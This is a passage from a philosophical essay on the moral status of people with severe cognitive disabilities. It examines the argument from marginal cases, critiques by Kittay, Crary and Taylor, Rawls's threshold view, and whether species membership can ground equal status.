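The critics' best example is another passage from Singer's 1994 book. He describes an unusual institution whose residents are intellectually well below the normal human level and cannot speak, but form complex relationships, live by a simple ethical code and seem to plan ahead. Singer then reveals that they are the chimpanzees of Arnhem Zoo. The surprise works only if readers have pictured disabled humans, as Singer expects them to, even though every detail he gave was about chimpanzees.

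The standard defence of the category is that it is only stipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay and Sophia Wong reply that readers will inevitably take the terms to refer to actual people, so a stipulation can't prevent misunderstanding or hurt. Stipulation also doesn't help with practical questions, such as the costs and benefits of inclusive schooling, because the answers depend on how many real people meet the description.

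Singer gave up this defence at Stony Brook, where, according to the transcript, he asked to "talk about real ones". McMahan may well be right that some humans have probably stopped developing within the chimpanzee's range, but his argument doesn't identify them, so any claim about Sesha needs evidence about her in particular. The encyclopedia describes the uncertainty about any actual individual as daunting even if McMahan is right. There is no agreement on what would count as adequate evidence of self-awareness, or on whether the same evidence means the same thing in a human as in an animal.

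### What a parent knows

The family and carers of a person with severe cognitive disabilities have most of the evidence about her. At a conference, Peter Singer mentioned taking his students to a neonatal unit in New Brunswick, apparently to learn about allowing severely disabled infants to die. Eva Kittay suggested that he also take them to a community of group homes for people with severe or multiple disabilities. Singer asked what the visit would add to the argument he had presented.

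If moral status depends on capacities, testimony from people who know the person well seems clearly relevant. Someone who has lived with a person who doesn't speak may know whom she recognises, what she finds funny and what she refuses to do, and a visitor could learn a little of this too. Parents can see more in a gesture than is there, which is a reason to check their reports, as with any witness who has a stake in the outcome, but not to ignore them. A philosopher who has never met the person may instead underestimate her capacities.

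The philosopher Licia Carlson told a conference that scholars with disabled relatives face a double bind (transcript in the University of Oregon's *Licia Carlson on moral authority*). If they object to comparisons between disabled people and animals, others can dismiss the objection as a product of their attachment. If moral discussion requires detachment, they can't take part. Yet some philosophers' theories depend on such attachments, because they hold that people with severe intellectual disabilities deserve consideration only because they matter to someone who is a full person.

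In his discussion of the fire, McMahan thinks the parents' commitment gives everyone, even a Martian, a reason to rescue the child. It would be strange to give a mother's attachment that much weight and then discount what she says about her daughter, though it wouldn't be contradictory, since an attachment can deserve respect without being a source of knowledge. Carlson would reverse the usual assumption and treat the family relationship as a model for ethical relations with people with intellectual disabilities.

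Crary makes the bolder claim that involvement with someone can reveal her value as well as facts about her. She attributes to Singer a "neutral conception of reason", on which we see the world more accurately the more we set aside our attitudes and attachments. On this conception, the fact that someone is human has no moral significance, so Singer looks for some further feature, such as a capacity, to ground her status. Crary rejects this conception. In her view, some aspects of mind are visible only from an engaged standpoint, and to see a human being properly is partly to see that she matters. If she is right, Kittay's love for Sesha puts Kittay in a better position to judge than Singer.

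But attachment can also blind people. Many slave owners loved their families, and that love did not improve their view of the people they owned. Crary answers that seeing well takes work, and that social movements and works of art can teach us to find importance in things we used to think unimportant. That may be true, but Singer can ask how we can distinguish better perception from a new bias, and it is hard to think of an answer that would satisfy someone who shares his starting point. Crary does establish that Singer's demand for grounds is itself a philosophical position, which he has to defend. She complains that when he responded to her in a journal in 2019, he simply restated his view.

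### Comparing disabled people with animals

The Nazis used comparisons like those that nauseated Kittay to justify murdering 200,000 psychiatric patients, and Crary discusses this history in *The Horrific History of Comparisons between Cognitive Disability and Animality* (2018). She finds part of the Nazis' logic in *The Descent of Man*, where Darwin arranges humans and animals on a single scale. He ranked some races below others, closer to animals, and ranked people with intellectual disabilities lowest of all, as throwbacks to a prehuman stage. Darwin opposed slavery, but he thought the ranking mattered morally, and Crary argues that this laid the groundwork for the eugenic violence of the next century.

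Flynn (2025) argues in *Denaturalizing Cognitive Disability* that people who liken a disabled person to an animal still know that she is human, so they place her fully in neither category and may stop applying the ordinary rules of care and protection to her. Animals and children can then be better protected than she is. Flynn also describes two related habits, treating disabled adults as infants and treating them as objects, as when people call someone a vegetable. Flynn connects the second habit with employment schemes that pay disabled workers a fraction of the minimum wage, and with the high rates of sexual abuse against disabled people.

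According to Crary, Singer typically replies that the comparison is not degrading, because his own politics are not noxious and he thinks animals matter. Kittay answers that "words carry the historical accretions of their usage". If people have long denigrated a group, she says, it makes little difference that the person now comparing its members with pigs is very fond of pigs. Kittay and Crary also find it ironic that Singer presents "speciesism" as akin to racism but argues against it with a kind of comparison that racists have often used.

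None of this shows that the comparison is inaccurate. Killers found it useful, which is a good reason to handle it carefully, but that history isn't evidence of how much harm a philosophy article does today. Nobody can state the argument from marginal cases without the comparison, because the overlap claim is a comparison between humans and animals. But it can be made without asking a mother, in front of an audience, how her daughter is superior to a pig. Crary asks for extreme care in making the comparison, but doesn't ask people to stop making it.

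### Disabled people as examples in someone else's argument

Even a tactful comparison uses one group of people to make a point about something else. Koshak and Reynolds recount how writers such as Regan and R. G. Frey gradually stopped using infants and people with dementia as examples, leaving only people with profound lifelong disabilities.

Rivera Fallas (2025), in *El argumento de los casos marginales*, points out that only humans with severe cognitive disabilities can lose moral status under the argument from marginal cases, since Singer allows it to be used either to raise the status of animals or to lower that of these humans. Nobody using the argument asks whether we have overrated the status of typical adults.

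Sunaura Taylor, a disabled writer and animal advocate, calls this "an offensive and frightening gamble" in The New Inquiry's *On Ableism and Animals*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Beasts of Burden*. Intellectually disabled people won basic rights and protections only within the past few decades, and she thinks philosophers do damage by debating the value of these people's lives, whatever they conclude.

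McMahan replies, in a passage Koshak and Reynolds quote, that these philosophers were not motivated at all by a wish to question the status of people with cognitive disabilities. That suggests they meant no harm, but people can be careless with others' interests without wishing them harm. A better reply is that if someone proposes that rights depend on the ability to reason, we have to ask what would happen to people who can't reason, because they are no safer if we don't ask.

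Koshak and Reynolds also claim that few proponents of the argument preserve the moral status of the disabled people it mentions. This seems too strong. Singer and McMahan do not preserve that status, but Taylor, who dislikes the argument, says many people use it to show that disabled people and animals both have moral value.

### Ability as the measure of worth

Critics attack the capacity claim itself in two ways. Koshak and Reynolds argue that nobody in this debate has said clearly what an ability is. Philosophers in many fields rely on the idea without analysing it, and Barbara Vetter says they mostly use abilities as "unexplained explainers".

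Suppose a woman reliably chooses between two drinks when her sister holds them up, but does nothing when a stranger does. Whether she counts as able to choose depends on whether we include what she can do with familiar help or only what she can do in a standard test. Typical adults also rely on teachers, calendars and each other, so it would be arbitrary to count help for them and not for her. A graded view needs a rule about when to count help before it can place anyone on the scale. McMahan faces a version of the same problem when he tries to distinguish a drug that awakens a potential from a graft that creates one.

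Rivera Fallas accepts that we can identify the capacities but asks why we value them. She says the argument from marginal cases exposes one prejudice, in favour of our species, while relying on another, which she calls ableist bias. It treats the abilities of a typical adult as the standard and everyone else as falling short. Changing the name to "species overlap" doesn't change this. Óscar Horta, who prefers the newer name, notes that a person who can't walk is not a marginal walker, just a person who doesn't walk. Rivera Fallas agrees, but says he still compares people by what they lack.

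Horta has a point when he says that earlier critics assume what the argument is meant to question. Regan examined other people's criteria to reject them, and showing what a criterion implies doesn't mean endorsing it. Rivera Fallas's charge applies much better to Singer, McMahan and Kagan, because they rank lives or beings partly by cognitive capacity.

She wrongly takes McMahan to hold that cognitive disability is a misfortune for which society owes compensation. His 1996 article argues nearly the opposite about people whose disability is congenital. A revised version of her criticism would still apply to him, since he thinks that people with radical cognitive disabilities cannot attain some of the most valuable goods, such as difficult achievements and deep mutual understanding, which philosophers prize.

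He could be right even if he thinks so because he is a philosopher. But the case for ranking by capacity depends heavily on what seems obvious to people, and bias would make that weaker evidence. McMahan's students, for instance, named capacities such as planning and language, which university students are presumably good at.

McMahan can still reply with his squirrel comparison. Anyone who thinks that killing a person is worse than killing a squirrel has to identify some difference between them, and a critic who denies that the difference is cognitive should say what it is.

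### Disability and animal liberation together

Taylor is willing to give up the ranking altogether. She acknowledges that her view resembles the most basic form of the argument from marginal cases. In her view, that form can even be anti-ableist, because it emphasises that no single ability shared by all humans gives us our value. She thinks the argument goes wrong when people decide which abilities are morally relevant. They choose those connected with reason, such as language, self-awareness and understanding death, and so make reason the standard for everybody.

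Taylor thinks ranking lives by rational thought harms animals too. She draws on Daniel Salomon, an autistic animal activist who argued in 2010 that a "neurotypical bias" in animal ethics keeps speciesism going, since such a ranking will always put humans at the top. Many people refuse to eat pigs because pigs are as intelligent as dogs, but eat chicken and fish without guilt. Taylor doesn't think a cow should have to be clever to be spared. In 2011, a German dairy cow named Yvonne escaped before her slaughter and evaded capture for more than three months. She became famous for outsmarting her pursuers, and a sanctuary bought her. Another cow whose escape made the news that year was caught and was not rescued.

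So she defends disabled people without claiming that humans are superior to animals. She doesn't object to every comparison between disabled people and animals. As a child she endured being likened to animals, and Crary describes how she has since reclaimed the comparison to oppose contempt for both groups. Crary similarly argues that all humans and all animals matter as the kinds of creatures they are, and that animals are not inferior.

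This position consistently resolves the conflict among the three claims described earlier. It keeps the equality of humans, drops the belief that they rank above animals, and does not use the capacity claim. But most people who believe in human equality also want to keep the belief that humans rank above animals. They think, as Bérubé does, that killing a person is worse than killing a squirrel.

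Taylor's argument may also still depend partly on capacities. To show that animals are not "voiceless", she points out that they cry out in pain, struggle and try to escape, and that a lobster bangs on the walls of the pot. These are signs that the animal can suffer and wants something. An infant with anencephaly gives no such signs, and it isn't clear what Taylor's reason for protecting that infant would be.

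### Objecting to moral status itself

Anita Silvers objects to the concept of moral status itself and would replace theories of it with an inclusive scheme of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that philosophers who set psychological or biological criteria for status ignore gradations in the characteristics they care about and overlook people's potential to show or develop them. Her own scheme of social cooperation would make no prior assumptions about what anyone can do.

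The complaint about gradations applies most strongly to threshold views, because a graded view, whatever its other faults, does take gradations into account. The encyclopedia's reply is that even if thinking about status tends to exclude people, we still have to ask whether a threshold can be justified.

Theories based on social cooperation have also left people out. Martha Nussbaum criticises Rawls because the parties to his imagined contract represent citizens who are "fully cooperating" over a complete life. Rawls postponed the question of disability to a later stage, which she considers both inadequate and too late. Silvers hopes to avoid this problem by starting from inclusion, but if a scheme is to include as many beings as possible, someone must still decide which beings it is possible to include.

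### What would show the graded view to be false

Correcting the facts about disabled people would not refute the graded view. If Kittay is right to doubt that anyone has a radical cognitive disability, moral status could depend on capacity without placing any human below a pig, and the graded view would do Sesha much less harm. Mistakes such as Singer's about Down syndrome are a reason not to trust philosophers to place individuals on the scale.

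A true claim can also do harm when people repeat it. As a utilitarian, Singer should count that harm when deciding whether to repeat the claim. In the 2019 forum he allowed that his views "may operate to the disadvantage of cognitively disabled humans", but weighed this against the suffering that humans inflict on a trillion or more vertebrates every year. That is a serious answer if the argument helps animals. Kittay, following Robert Nozick, expects the argument to worsen the treatment of humans more than it improves the treatment of animals. These are rival predictions about how people will react, and the truth of the graded view doesn't depend on which is right.

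Bérubé made a related argument to McMahan at the conference. He said that every attempt to exclude some humans from the category of rights-bearing beings has had vicious and catastrophic results, so we have learned to err on the side of caution and include every human born. He added that we can then think about philosophers' proposals to consider animals too. McMahan replied with the squirrel example, which rather misses the point, because Bérubé was giving a reason to adopt a rule, not explaining what moral status rests on. But for the same reason, Bérubé didn't answer McMahan's question. His argument supports treating all humans as if they had full moral status, whether or not they do.

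Refuting the graded view requires refuting the capacity claim. Crary, Taylor and Rivera Fallas give reasons to doubt that claim, which may be enough for someone willing to stop ranking humans above animals. Bérubé is not willing to do so, because he believes in human equality and agrees with McMahan about the squirrel. He therefore needs to find something that Sesha and McMahan share and a squirrel lacks.

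## Equal status above a minimum level of capacity

Sesha and McMahan have very different capacities, but they could still have equal moral status if both have enough of some capacity and a squirrel doesn't. Views of this type still base status on capacity, but having more of it makes no difference above a threshold, so everyone above the threshold has the same status as Einstein.

### Rawls's circle

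The best-known version comes from Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls argues that moral persons have a claim to equal justice. A moral person can have a plan for her life and a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. A possible objection is that equality can't rest on these or any other natural capacities, because people have them to different degrees.

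One way to avoid basing equality on a natural feature is to make it a procedural rule, under which we treat everyone alike unless someone can justify an exception. Rawls finds this too weak because the rule doesn't limit what counts as a justification, so a slave or caste system could satisfy it. The rule also leaves open who counts as "everyone", and to settle that we would need to pick out some natural feature after all.

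He therefore uses a range property, like being inside a circle. One person may have a much stronger sense of justice than another, but if both reach the minimum, they are equally within the range. Someone who is unusually impartial may make a good judge and may enjoy the benefits of the job, but she has the same basic liberties as everyone else.

Rawls thinks this solution is too obvious to miss. He suspects that people who think basing equality on natural capacities would undermine it are assuming that a moral theory must maximize something. If a theory required maximizing satisfaction, it could make sense to adjust people's rights according to how productive or easily satisfied they are, but his own theory does not require this. He also rejects a principle much like the one McMahan later suggested, under which society would make the same proportionate contribution to helping each person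 achieve the best life open to them. He objects, among other things, that talented people could then claim more resources than others.

### Just below the line and far above it

The circle shows that unequal capacities can support equal status, but it doesn't explain why they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitive disability asks how a small difference in capacity at the threshold can greatly affect a being's rights while much larger differences above the threshold can have no effect.

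Small differences sometimes matter a great deal. A plank that just reaches the far bank of a stream will get you across, while one a few centimetres shorter is useless and one twice as long works no better. If a capacity had an equally definite use, that would explain why falling just short of the minimum matters and why exceeding it doesn't. Rawls suggests such a use when he writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice". A person can take part in a shared system of justice if, and only if, they have the minimum capacity.

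People can have some of the abilities needed to take part in a system of justice without having all of them. A four-year-old can take turns and complain about cheating years before she can understand a contract, and some adults can keep to fair arrangements if someone helps them. Rawls concedes that the idea of moral personality is vague, and prefers to settle hard cases as they arise in particular problems. He is right that a vague threshold doesn't make rights vary with capacity. Still, two people near the threshold might be so alike that nobody could tell which of them met it, yet one would have strong rights against being killed or used that the other lacked. Warren avoids this sudden drop by letting status rise gradually up to the threshold, but people below it then have different degrees of moral status.

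Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, borrows Richard Arneson's phrase "pressure of reason" to describe the problem of differences above the minimum. If having some rationality gives a person worth, we should expect having more to give her more worth, unless there is a special reason why it wouldn't. Kirby argues that range properties only shift this problem. One of his examples is the property of being more than ten metres long. All objects over ten metres have this property equally, but some are longer than others, and anyone who cared about length to begin with will probably still care about those differences.

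Rawls's point about maximizing removes one common reason for attending to differences in capacity above the minimum, but someone could reject maximizing and still think that greater capacities justify stronger rights. Rawls admits that he has not strictly argued for his basis of equality, which he calls the natural completion of his theory.

### Respect without inspection

The political philosopher Ian Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, offers a positive reason to ignore the differences. He thinks respecting people involves not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents, if those capacities are above a minimum. He calls this opacity respect, because we treat the other person as opaque.

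A driving licence works in a similar way. A driver who barely passed the test has the same licence as one who passed easily, and a police officer who stops either driver should not ask about their marks. The drivers' skill may differ, but the licence depends only on having passed. Carter likewise says that range properties are common in social life, and that we can have good reasons to attend to them without denying that the underlying capacities vary. He thinks people construct one another's moral and political status and ought to base it on the range property.

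Carter's view answers the question about large differences better than Rawls's does. If an official weighted each citizen's complaint by her score on a reasoning test, people with low scores could reasonably feel insulted, even if the test were accurate. A woman with a mild intellectual disability gains a good deal from Carter's view, because under it others may not give her a lower status even when they can see she reasons less well than they do.

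The requirement does much less for people below the minimum, because it begins at the threshold and so doesn't stop anyone from acting on an assessment of someone below it. Finding out who is below the threshold also requires assessing people. A short conversation settles the matter for most adults, but a person who doesn't speak may face repeated tests, so the people whose status is most in doubt get the least protection from inspection. It is also hard to see why examining someone's abilities should be insulting if she is just above the threshold but acceptable if she is just below it.

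One could extend the idea by presuming that every adult has the minimum capacity and refusing to test anyone. That may be a good rule for deciding who can vote. But if the presumption is false of some people, the rule would have us treat them as if they had full moral status without showing that they have it. Refusing to assess someone out of respect can also harm them. Sesha's carers need to find out what she understands and enjoys, and they would neglect her if they didn't try.

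### People below Rawls's minimum

Rawls says the capacity for moral personality is enough to entitle someone to equal justice, and he leaves open whether it is necessary. He doesn't expect the question to matter much in practice, because the minimum is low and only "scattered individuals" fail to reach it. He thinks withholding justice from these people would be unwise even if the capacity were necessary, because the risk to just institutions would be too great.

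That reason protects them for the sake of institutions, so it can't show that they have full moral status. More promisingly, Rawls counts the potential for moral personality as sufficient, whether or not it has been developed, which is how he includes infants. He also assures equal justice to anyone who could have joined the original agreement but for "fortuitous circumstances". A generous reading of this would include Sesha, though it would base her status on what she could have been. Rawls doesn't adopt that reading. He writes that people more or less permanently deprived of moral personality may present a difficulty, that he cannot examine it there, and that he assumes it would not materially affect his account of equality.

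Shortly afterwards, Rawls says it seems that we don't owe strict justice to creatures that lack a sense of justice. He is discussing animals, to which he thinks we owe compassion and humanity instead. If the remark applies to all creatures, then we don't owe strict justice to humans who lack a sense of justice either. If it applies only to animals, then the exclusion must depend on something besides lacking a sense of justice, which Rawls doesn't identify.

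Nussbaum's complaint that Rawls takes up disability too late applies here, because the parties to the contract choose the basic principles before anyone considers people like Sesha. Nussbaum would have a guardian vote or serve on a jury for a person who can't, much as guardians already handle property and contracts. Her proposal shows what equal respect would require, but not why we owe it to someone who lacks Rawls's two capacities.

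Matilda Carter (2025) points out in *Severe Cognitive Disability and the Relationship between Moral and Social Equality* that theories of social justice usually start from moral equality. If that starting point is right, we have duties of social justice towards people with dementia only if they are our moral equals. Carter defends their equality against philosophers who think that advanced dementia can take it away. The same reasoning about social justice would apply to people with lifelong disabilities.

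In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay explains why arguments that work for other disabled people don't apply to her daughter, Sesha. With adequate support, people with physical disabilities have shown that they can direct their own lives, as Kant's and Rawls's accounts of dignity require. Kittay doesn't expect any amount of support to enable Sesha to reciprocate in a scheme of social cooperation. She recalls that the director of Sesha's group home once saw a carer wheeling Sesha, wrapped in a towel, out of the bathroom near a public area where male residents might meet her. The director thought this an offence to Sesha's dignity and moved her to a more private room.

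Kittay admired the decision but wondered what the offence was, since Sesha may not have felt slighted. The director might have been projecting onto her the feelings of a typical young woman. Kittay nevertheless thinks we owe Sesha the same dignity as anyone else, and that equal dignity must be "performance invariant", meaning it doesn't depend on what a person manages to do. This requirement counts against Rawls's minimum, but it would also count against most of the less demanding minimums that philosophers have proposed instead.

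### Lower and different minimums

A minimum can exclude many more people than Rawls intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Kantian accounts require autonomy or moral responsibility, which seems to leave out infants as well as adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Accounts that require the ability to take part in a moral community might exclude even highly intelligent psychopaths. Other philosophers have looked for capacities that more humans share.

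Bérubé proposed the capacity to communicate as the minimum, and Leslie Francis and Richard Norman proposed minimal communication with other humans. Either standard could cover people with little or no speech who use signs, gestures or looks, probably including Sesha, whom Kittay describes as sociable and responsive. People who respond to nobody would still not qualify, and perhaps newborns wouldn't either. Chimpanzees would qualify, and so would dogs, which can ask humans for food and walks. Francis and Norman's standard might include dogs but exclude wolves, which would be odd, since wolves communicate well with each other.

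Communication also looks more like evidence of what matters than like the thing itself. Some people may be conscious but unable to show it, and tests of behaviour or brain activity can miss this. If such a person regained the ability to communicate, we would think she had full moral status all along.

Agnieszka Jaworska proposes the capacity to value or care as the threshold. Caring about someone involves being glad when she does well and anxious when she is in danger, and these feelings must form a coherent pattern over time. It therefore takes more than wanting something from her. People can care without being able to plan their lives or defend their choices, so the threshold includes young children, many people with dementia and many with severe intellectual disabilities. It excludes newborns and anyone whose feelings last only as long as whatever causes them. McMahan already accepts caring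 as one way to meet his own threshold.

But an elephant that stays with an injured calf seems to care about it, and so does a dog that pines for its owner. One could ask for more, such as the thought that something is worth caring about. That would probably exclude the dog, but it would exclude toddlers and some disabled adults as well. (Jaworska's later proposal with Julie Tannenbaum depends on what a being could do if someone reared it, and belongs with the appeals to relationships.)

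The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kittay the proposal that being able to give and receive love is enough for equal status. In her lecture, Kittay says that people such as Sesha can do both, even if they don't always show it in the usual ways. This standard includes many people who could never meet Rawls's minimum, though not those who are unaware of anyone else. It may also exclude a few people of ordinary intelligence who love nobody. Among animals, dogs are the obvious candidates.

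An argument from giving and receiving love has to rest mainly on the giving. Parents can love an infant with anencephaly, but a child can also love a teddy bear, so we learn little about the recipient from the fact that it is loved. But giving love is something a person does, and some people may be unable to do it. If dignity must be performance invariant, as Kittay says, she can't hold that having dignity requires giving love. She could still treat Sesha's affection as one sufficient ground for dignity among others, but then she needs another ground for people who can't love.

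Sentience excludes the fewest humans of all these minimums. It includes newborns and people who recognise nobody, provided they can feel comfort or distress, but excludes infants with anencephaly and others with no capacity for consciousness. It also makes the line easier to defend. Kirby distinguishes a range property, such as being longer than ten metres, from what he calls a bare property, such as having some length. Only a range property requires somebody to choose a number. If being sentient to any degree is enough, nobody has to explain why a little less sentience would have been too little. A being that can't feel anything also arguably has nothing at stake in how we treat it.

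Pigs, hens and mice are sentient too. If sentience were enough for full moral status, killing a mouse to save two people would be as serious a wrong as killing a third person to save them, which very few people believe. A theorist could attach weaker protections to sentience, but then sentience would give Sesha only those weaker protections as well.

Lowering the minimum can therefore shrink the excluded group from everyone without a sense of justice to only those who feel nothing at all. But any minimum low enough to include nearly all humans also includes many animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status finds no account that gives full moral status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments without also giving it to most animals. Combining the capacities doesn't solve the problem. If any one of them is enough, every animal that has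 one qualifies, and if several are required, some of the people included by the lower minimum are excluded again.

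## Species membership as a reason for equal status

Sesha and infants with anencephaly are human and pigs are not, so species membership separates all humans from pigs, which no capacity did. Being human also doesn't come in degrees. Einstein was no more human than his neighbour, so nobody has to explain why differences above a minimum don't count. Defenders of this view must still explain why being human matters morally if it is just a biological classification, like being a mammal.

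Some philosophers argue that we owe other humans something because they are related to us, much as parents owe something to their own children. Others deny that "human being" is just a biological term.

### The tie of birth

T. M. Scanlon thinks that acting morally means acting in ways we could justify to others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he connects being owed a justification with having attitudes that respond to reasons, and he recognises that some humans lack that capacity. But in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" gives us a strong reason to accord it the same status as other humans. He denies that this is prejudice, because the reason comes from our own relation to the being. (He imagines a trustee objecting on behalf of people who can't assess principles themselves.)

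Relations often give us reasons in this way. A man who learns that a stranger is his half-sister gains a reason to care how she is doing, although he has learned nothing about her abilities. Ordinary kinship weakens with distance, but Scanlon's tie does not, because a cousin and a stranger on another continent are equally "of human born". This helps a defender of equal status.

It is less clear why a tie of birth should count only within the species, since humans and chimpanzees have common ancestors. In a chapter of Cavalieri and Singer's *The Great Ape Project* (1993), James Rachels discusses this kinship and quotes the botanist Asa Gray, who told the theological faculty at Yale in 1880 that there is "a sort of meanness in the wish to ignore the tie" between us and animals. Rachels bases the apes' rights on their intelligence and their social and emotional lives, though, not on shared genes.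 Scanlon could reply that other humans are much closer relatives of ours than chimpanzees are. But if closeness matters, we also have a stronger tie to some humans than to others.

### Williams's human point of view

In a lecture called "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams defended favouring humans without relying on birth. In his own summary, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says that philosophers who call this outlook a prejudice are partly trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

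Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out Williams's reasoning. Because our ethics comes from us, we should expect much of it to be about us. Williams claims only that "human beings matter more to us", not that they are more important in the universe as a whole. Language and culture don't give this preference a neutral justification. Insects have amazing capacities too, and Williams thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which ours are simply better. We value language and culture largely because we happen to have them. So a philosopher who replaces the criterion "is human" with a list of capacities, a view Williams calls personism, is still judging from a human point of view.

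Some personists appeal to an ideal observer who impartially takes in everyone's experiences. Williams replies that anyone who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and would want to annihilate the planet. He thinks we already have reasons from within human life to extend our sympathies to more people and to animals.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a personist needs no cosmic ranking and can simply say that suffering is bad. Grau answers that Williams has no real disagreement with someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams would only point out that this person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's.

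That reply concedes a lot. If caring about humans as such and caring about capacities are on an equal footing, then McMahan's students made no mistake in naming capacities. Grau finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling and claims only that being human is one legitimate moral consideration. He leaves open how much it counts and allows that an animal could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's. This position does not establish that Sesha has full moral status.

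### The comparison with racism

Singer thinks that favouring our own species is wrong for the same reason as racism and sexism, because all three are based on a characteristic that doesn't matter morally. Cushing, in *Against "Humanism"*, quotes Bonnie Steinbock's reply that we treat animals differently not simply because they have fur and feathers, but because they really do differ from humans. But if the relevant differences are capacities, her reply defends only the humans who have them. Kagan, as Hopster reports, instead says that racists rely on false factual claims, while people who favour humans can rely on a moral intuition. But racists can rely on intuitions too, as in the earlier example of the white man's pain.

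Williams noticed that people defend favouring humans differently from how they defend racism and sexism. Racists and sexists usually either discriminate without stating a reason or offer a rationalization, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. People who favour humans do so openly, for example when they talk about human rights, and give "it's a human being" as their reason. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, because racists could also give "he's white" as their only reason. According to Grau, Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and Williams admitted that the difference doesn't rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

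Williams also pointed out that oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, which animals will never do. Defenders of people with severe cognitive disabilities should be wary of that contrast, since Sesha can't speak for herself either.

The comparison with racism shows that favouring a group needs a defence, but it doesn't rule one out, since nearly everyone thinks parents may favour their own children. People have also fought racism by insisting that its victims are human beings, which gives some support to the view that species membership matters morally. This doesn't settle the matter, because one can also fight contempt for people from the next province by insisting that they are French too. We still need to know whether sharing a species is more like belonging to a family or belonging to a race.

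### Fellowship

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that membership in a nation might give people equal status, because a nation is a focus of collective identity. He thinks species membership could not, because hardly anyone's sense of who they are involves being human rather than, say, a rabbit. Robert Nozick similarly observed that nobody boasts about having an opposable thumb.

Williams replied that people may not notice their loyalty to our species because humans have never met another creature that can "answer back" with arguments and a worldview of its own. In a world with only one country, people might not notice any national feeling either. If another advanced species turned up, we might quickly become proud of our shared history.

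A defender could also appeal to fellowship instead of pride. Humans have similar bodies and similar ways of moving, feeling and communicating, and these similarities can create a sense of fellowship despite very large differences in mental capacity. A stranger can recognise a smile on Sesha's face at once, but would need some training to read a dolphin's mood.

A sense of fellowship with other humans may explain why we treat one another as equals, but that doesn't make it a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why, if this feeling reflected what matters morally, we wouldn't feel it more towards an intelligent and morally sensitive Martian than towards a human infant who seems unresponsive to everyone. Some people also feel no fellowship with a person who has a profound disability. Anyone who believes in equality will want to say that these people are missing something,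 but that is hard to say if the feeling is what creates the status.

The philosopher Logi Gunnarsson suggests that species membership can justify equal status because humans can benefit from relationships with other humans in ways that they can't benefit from anything else. But dogs may also benefit from their relationships with us in ways that nothing else could replace, and an infant with anencephaly can't benefit at all.

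McMahan's doubts about identity are consistent with the slight partiality towards our own species that he allowed in the case of the fire, because a slight preference needs much less support than equal status does. He also accepts that our special ties to people with radical cognitive disabilities give us reasons to enhance their capacities, and that these reasons don't apply to animals. But he says these reasons have nothing to do with equality.

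### The Martians

McMahan uses his Martians to show how limited the tie of birth is. Suppose a Martian needs a heart to save another Martian and could take one from a typical human adult, a woman with a radical cognitive disability, or a chimpanzee whose capacities are similar to hers. The typical adult's capacities give the Martian a reason to spare him. The woman lacks those capacities, and she has no tie of birth to the Martian, so such ties give the Martian no more reason to spare her than to spare the chimpanzee.

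The Martian might still have an indirect reason to spare her, because it should respect our attachments as we should respect theirs. If the tie of birth connects her with all of us, she has this protection even without living parents, so she is better off than the orphaned child in McMahan's version of the fire. But the Martian would be sparing her for our sake, much as one leaves a neighbour's favourite tree alone. This reason would disappear if every other human died, even though nothing about her would have changed.

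Human visitors to Mars would likewise have no direct reason to give a Martian child with a similar disability higher status than a comparable animal.

Full moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone who can understand them. On this account, Sesha has that status only in relation to other humans, while McMahan, because of his capacities, has it in relation to everyone. The difference has little practical effect, because there are no Martians and everyone who could actually harm Sesha is human and so bound by the tie of birth. But someone who believes that Sesha and McMahan are equals can't be satisfied with this account.

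In another chapter of *The Great Ape Project*, Colin McGinn asks readers to imagine a future in which apes are the stronger species and some gorillas sell humans as pets or for medical experiments. McGinn thinks that our power over other species is just luck, so we should ask which moral principles we would want a stronger species to follow. We would hardly accept that gorillas may experiment on us because we weren't born to gorillas. A defender of partiality can agree, and say that gorillas may rescue other gorillas first but may not use us. But then partiality doesn't explain why they may not use us.

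Williams considered aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspected that personists would end up collaborating with the aliens. He would resist out of loyalty to the species, as a people might defend its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. Such loyalty may well give us a reason to resist without giving the aliens a reason to stop. People like Sesha would also need someone else to resist for them.

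### What partiality can deliver

In the earlier example of the hospital with one ventilator, we used invented figures of 320 for the typical adult's interest in living and 60 for the disabled adult's. We can express partiality towards humans as a bonus of 100 for being human, and add to the example a chimpanzee whose interest in living is also 60.

| Patient | Interest in living | With a bonus of 100 for being human |
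|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 320 | 420 |
| Adult with a radical cognitive disability | 60 | 160 |
| Chimpanzee | 60 | 60 |

The bonus puts the disabled adult well ahead of the chimpanzee, as most people would want, but she is still 260 behind the typical adult. Doubling the figures for humans instead would widen that gap to 520. Since both adults are equally human, partiality towards humans can't favour her over the typical adult, so it can't close the gap.

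Partiality also has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to kill a human with a severe cognitive disability to save others. If she has full moral status, we may not kill her for her organs, even to save five other people. But those five were also born to humans, so partiality gives us as much reason to care about each of them as about her, and together those reasons would favour saving the five. Protecting her requires a limit on what we may do for people we care about, and caring about her more wouldn't provide that limit unless we cared about her more than about all five together.

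Scanlon has a better reply. Instead of proposing a bonus, he argues that the tie of birth gives us a reason to accept that our actions must be justifiable to her. She, or someone speaking for her, could surely object to a principle that let us take her organs, so his argument, if it works, gives her something close to a right. Its weak point is the claim that a relation can give us a reason to accord someone full moral status. The man who discovers a half-sister has a new reason to help her, but she had full moral status before he knew she existed. Ordinary kinship adds duties towards people who already have that status, so it is poor evidence that kinship can confer it.

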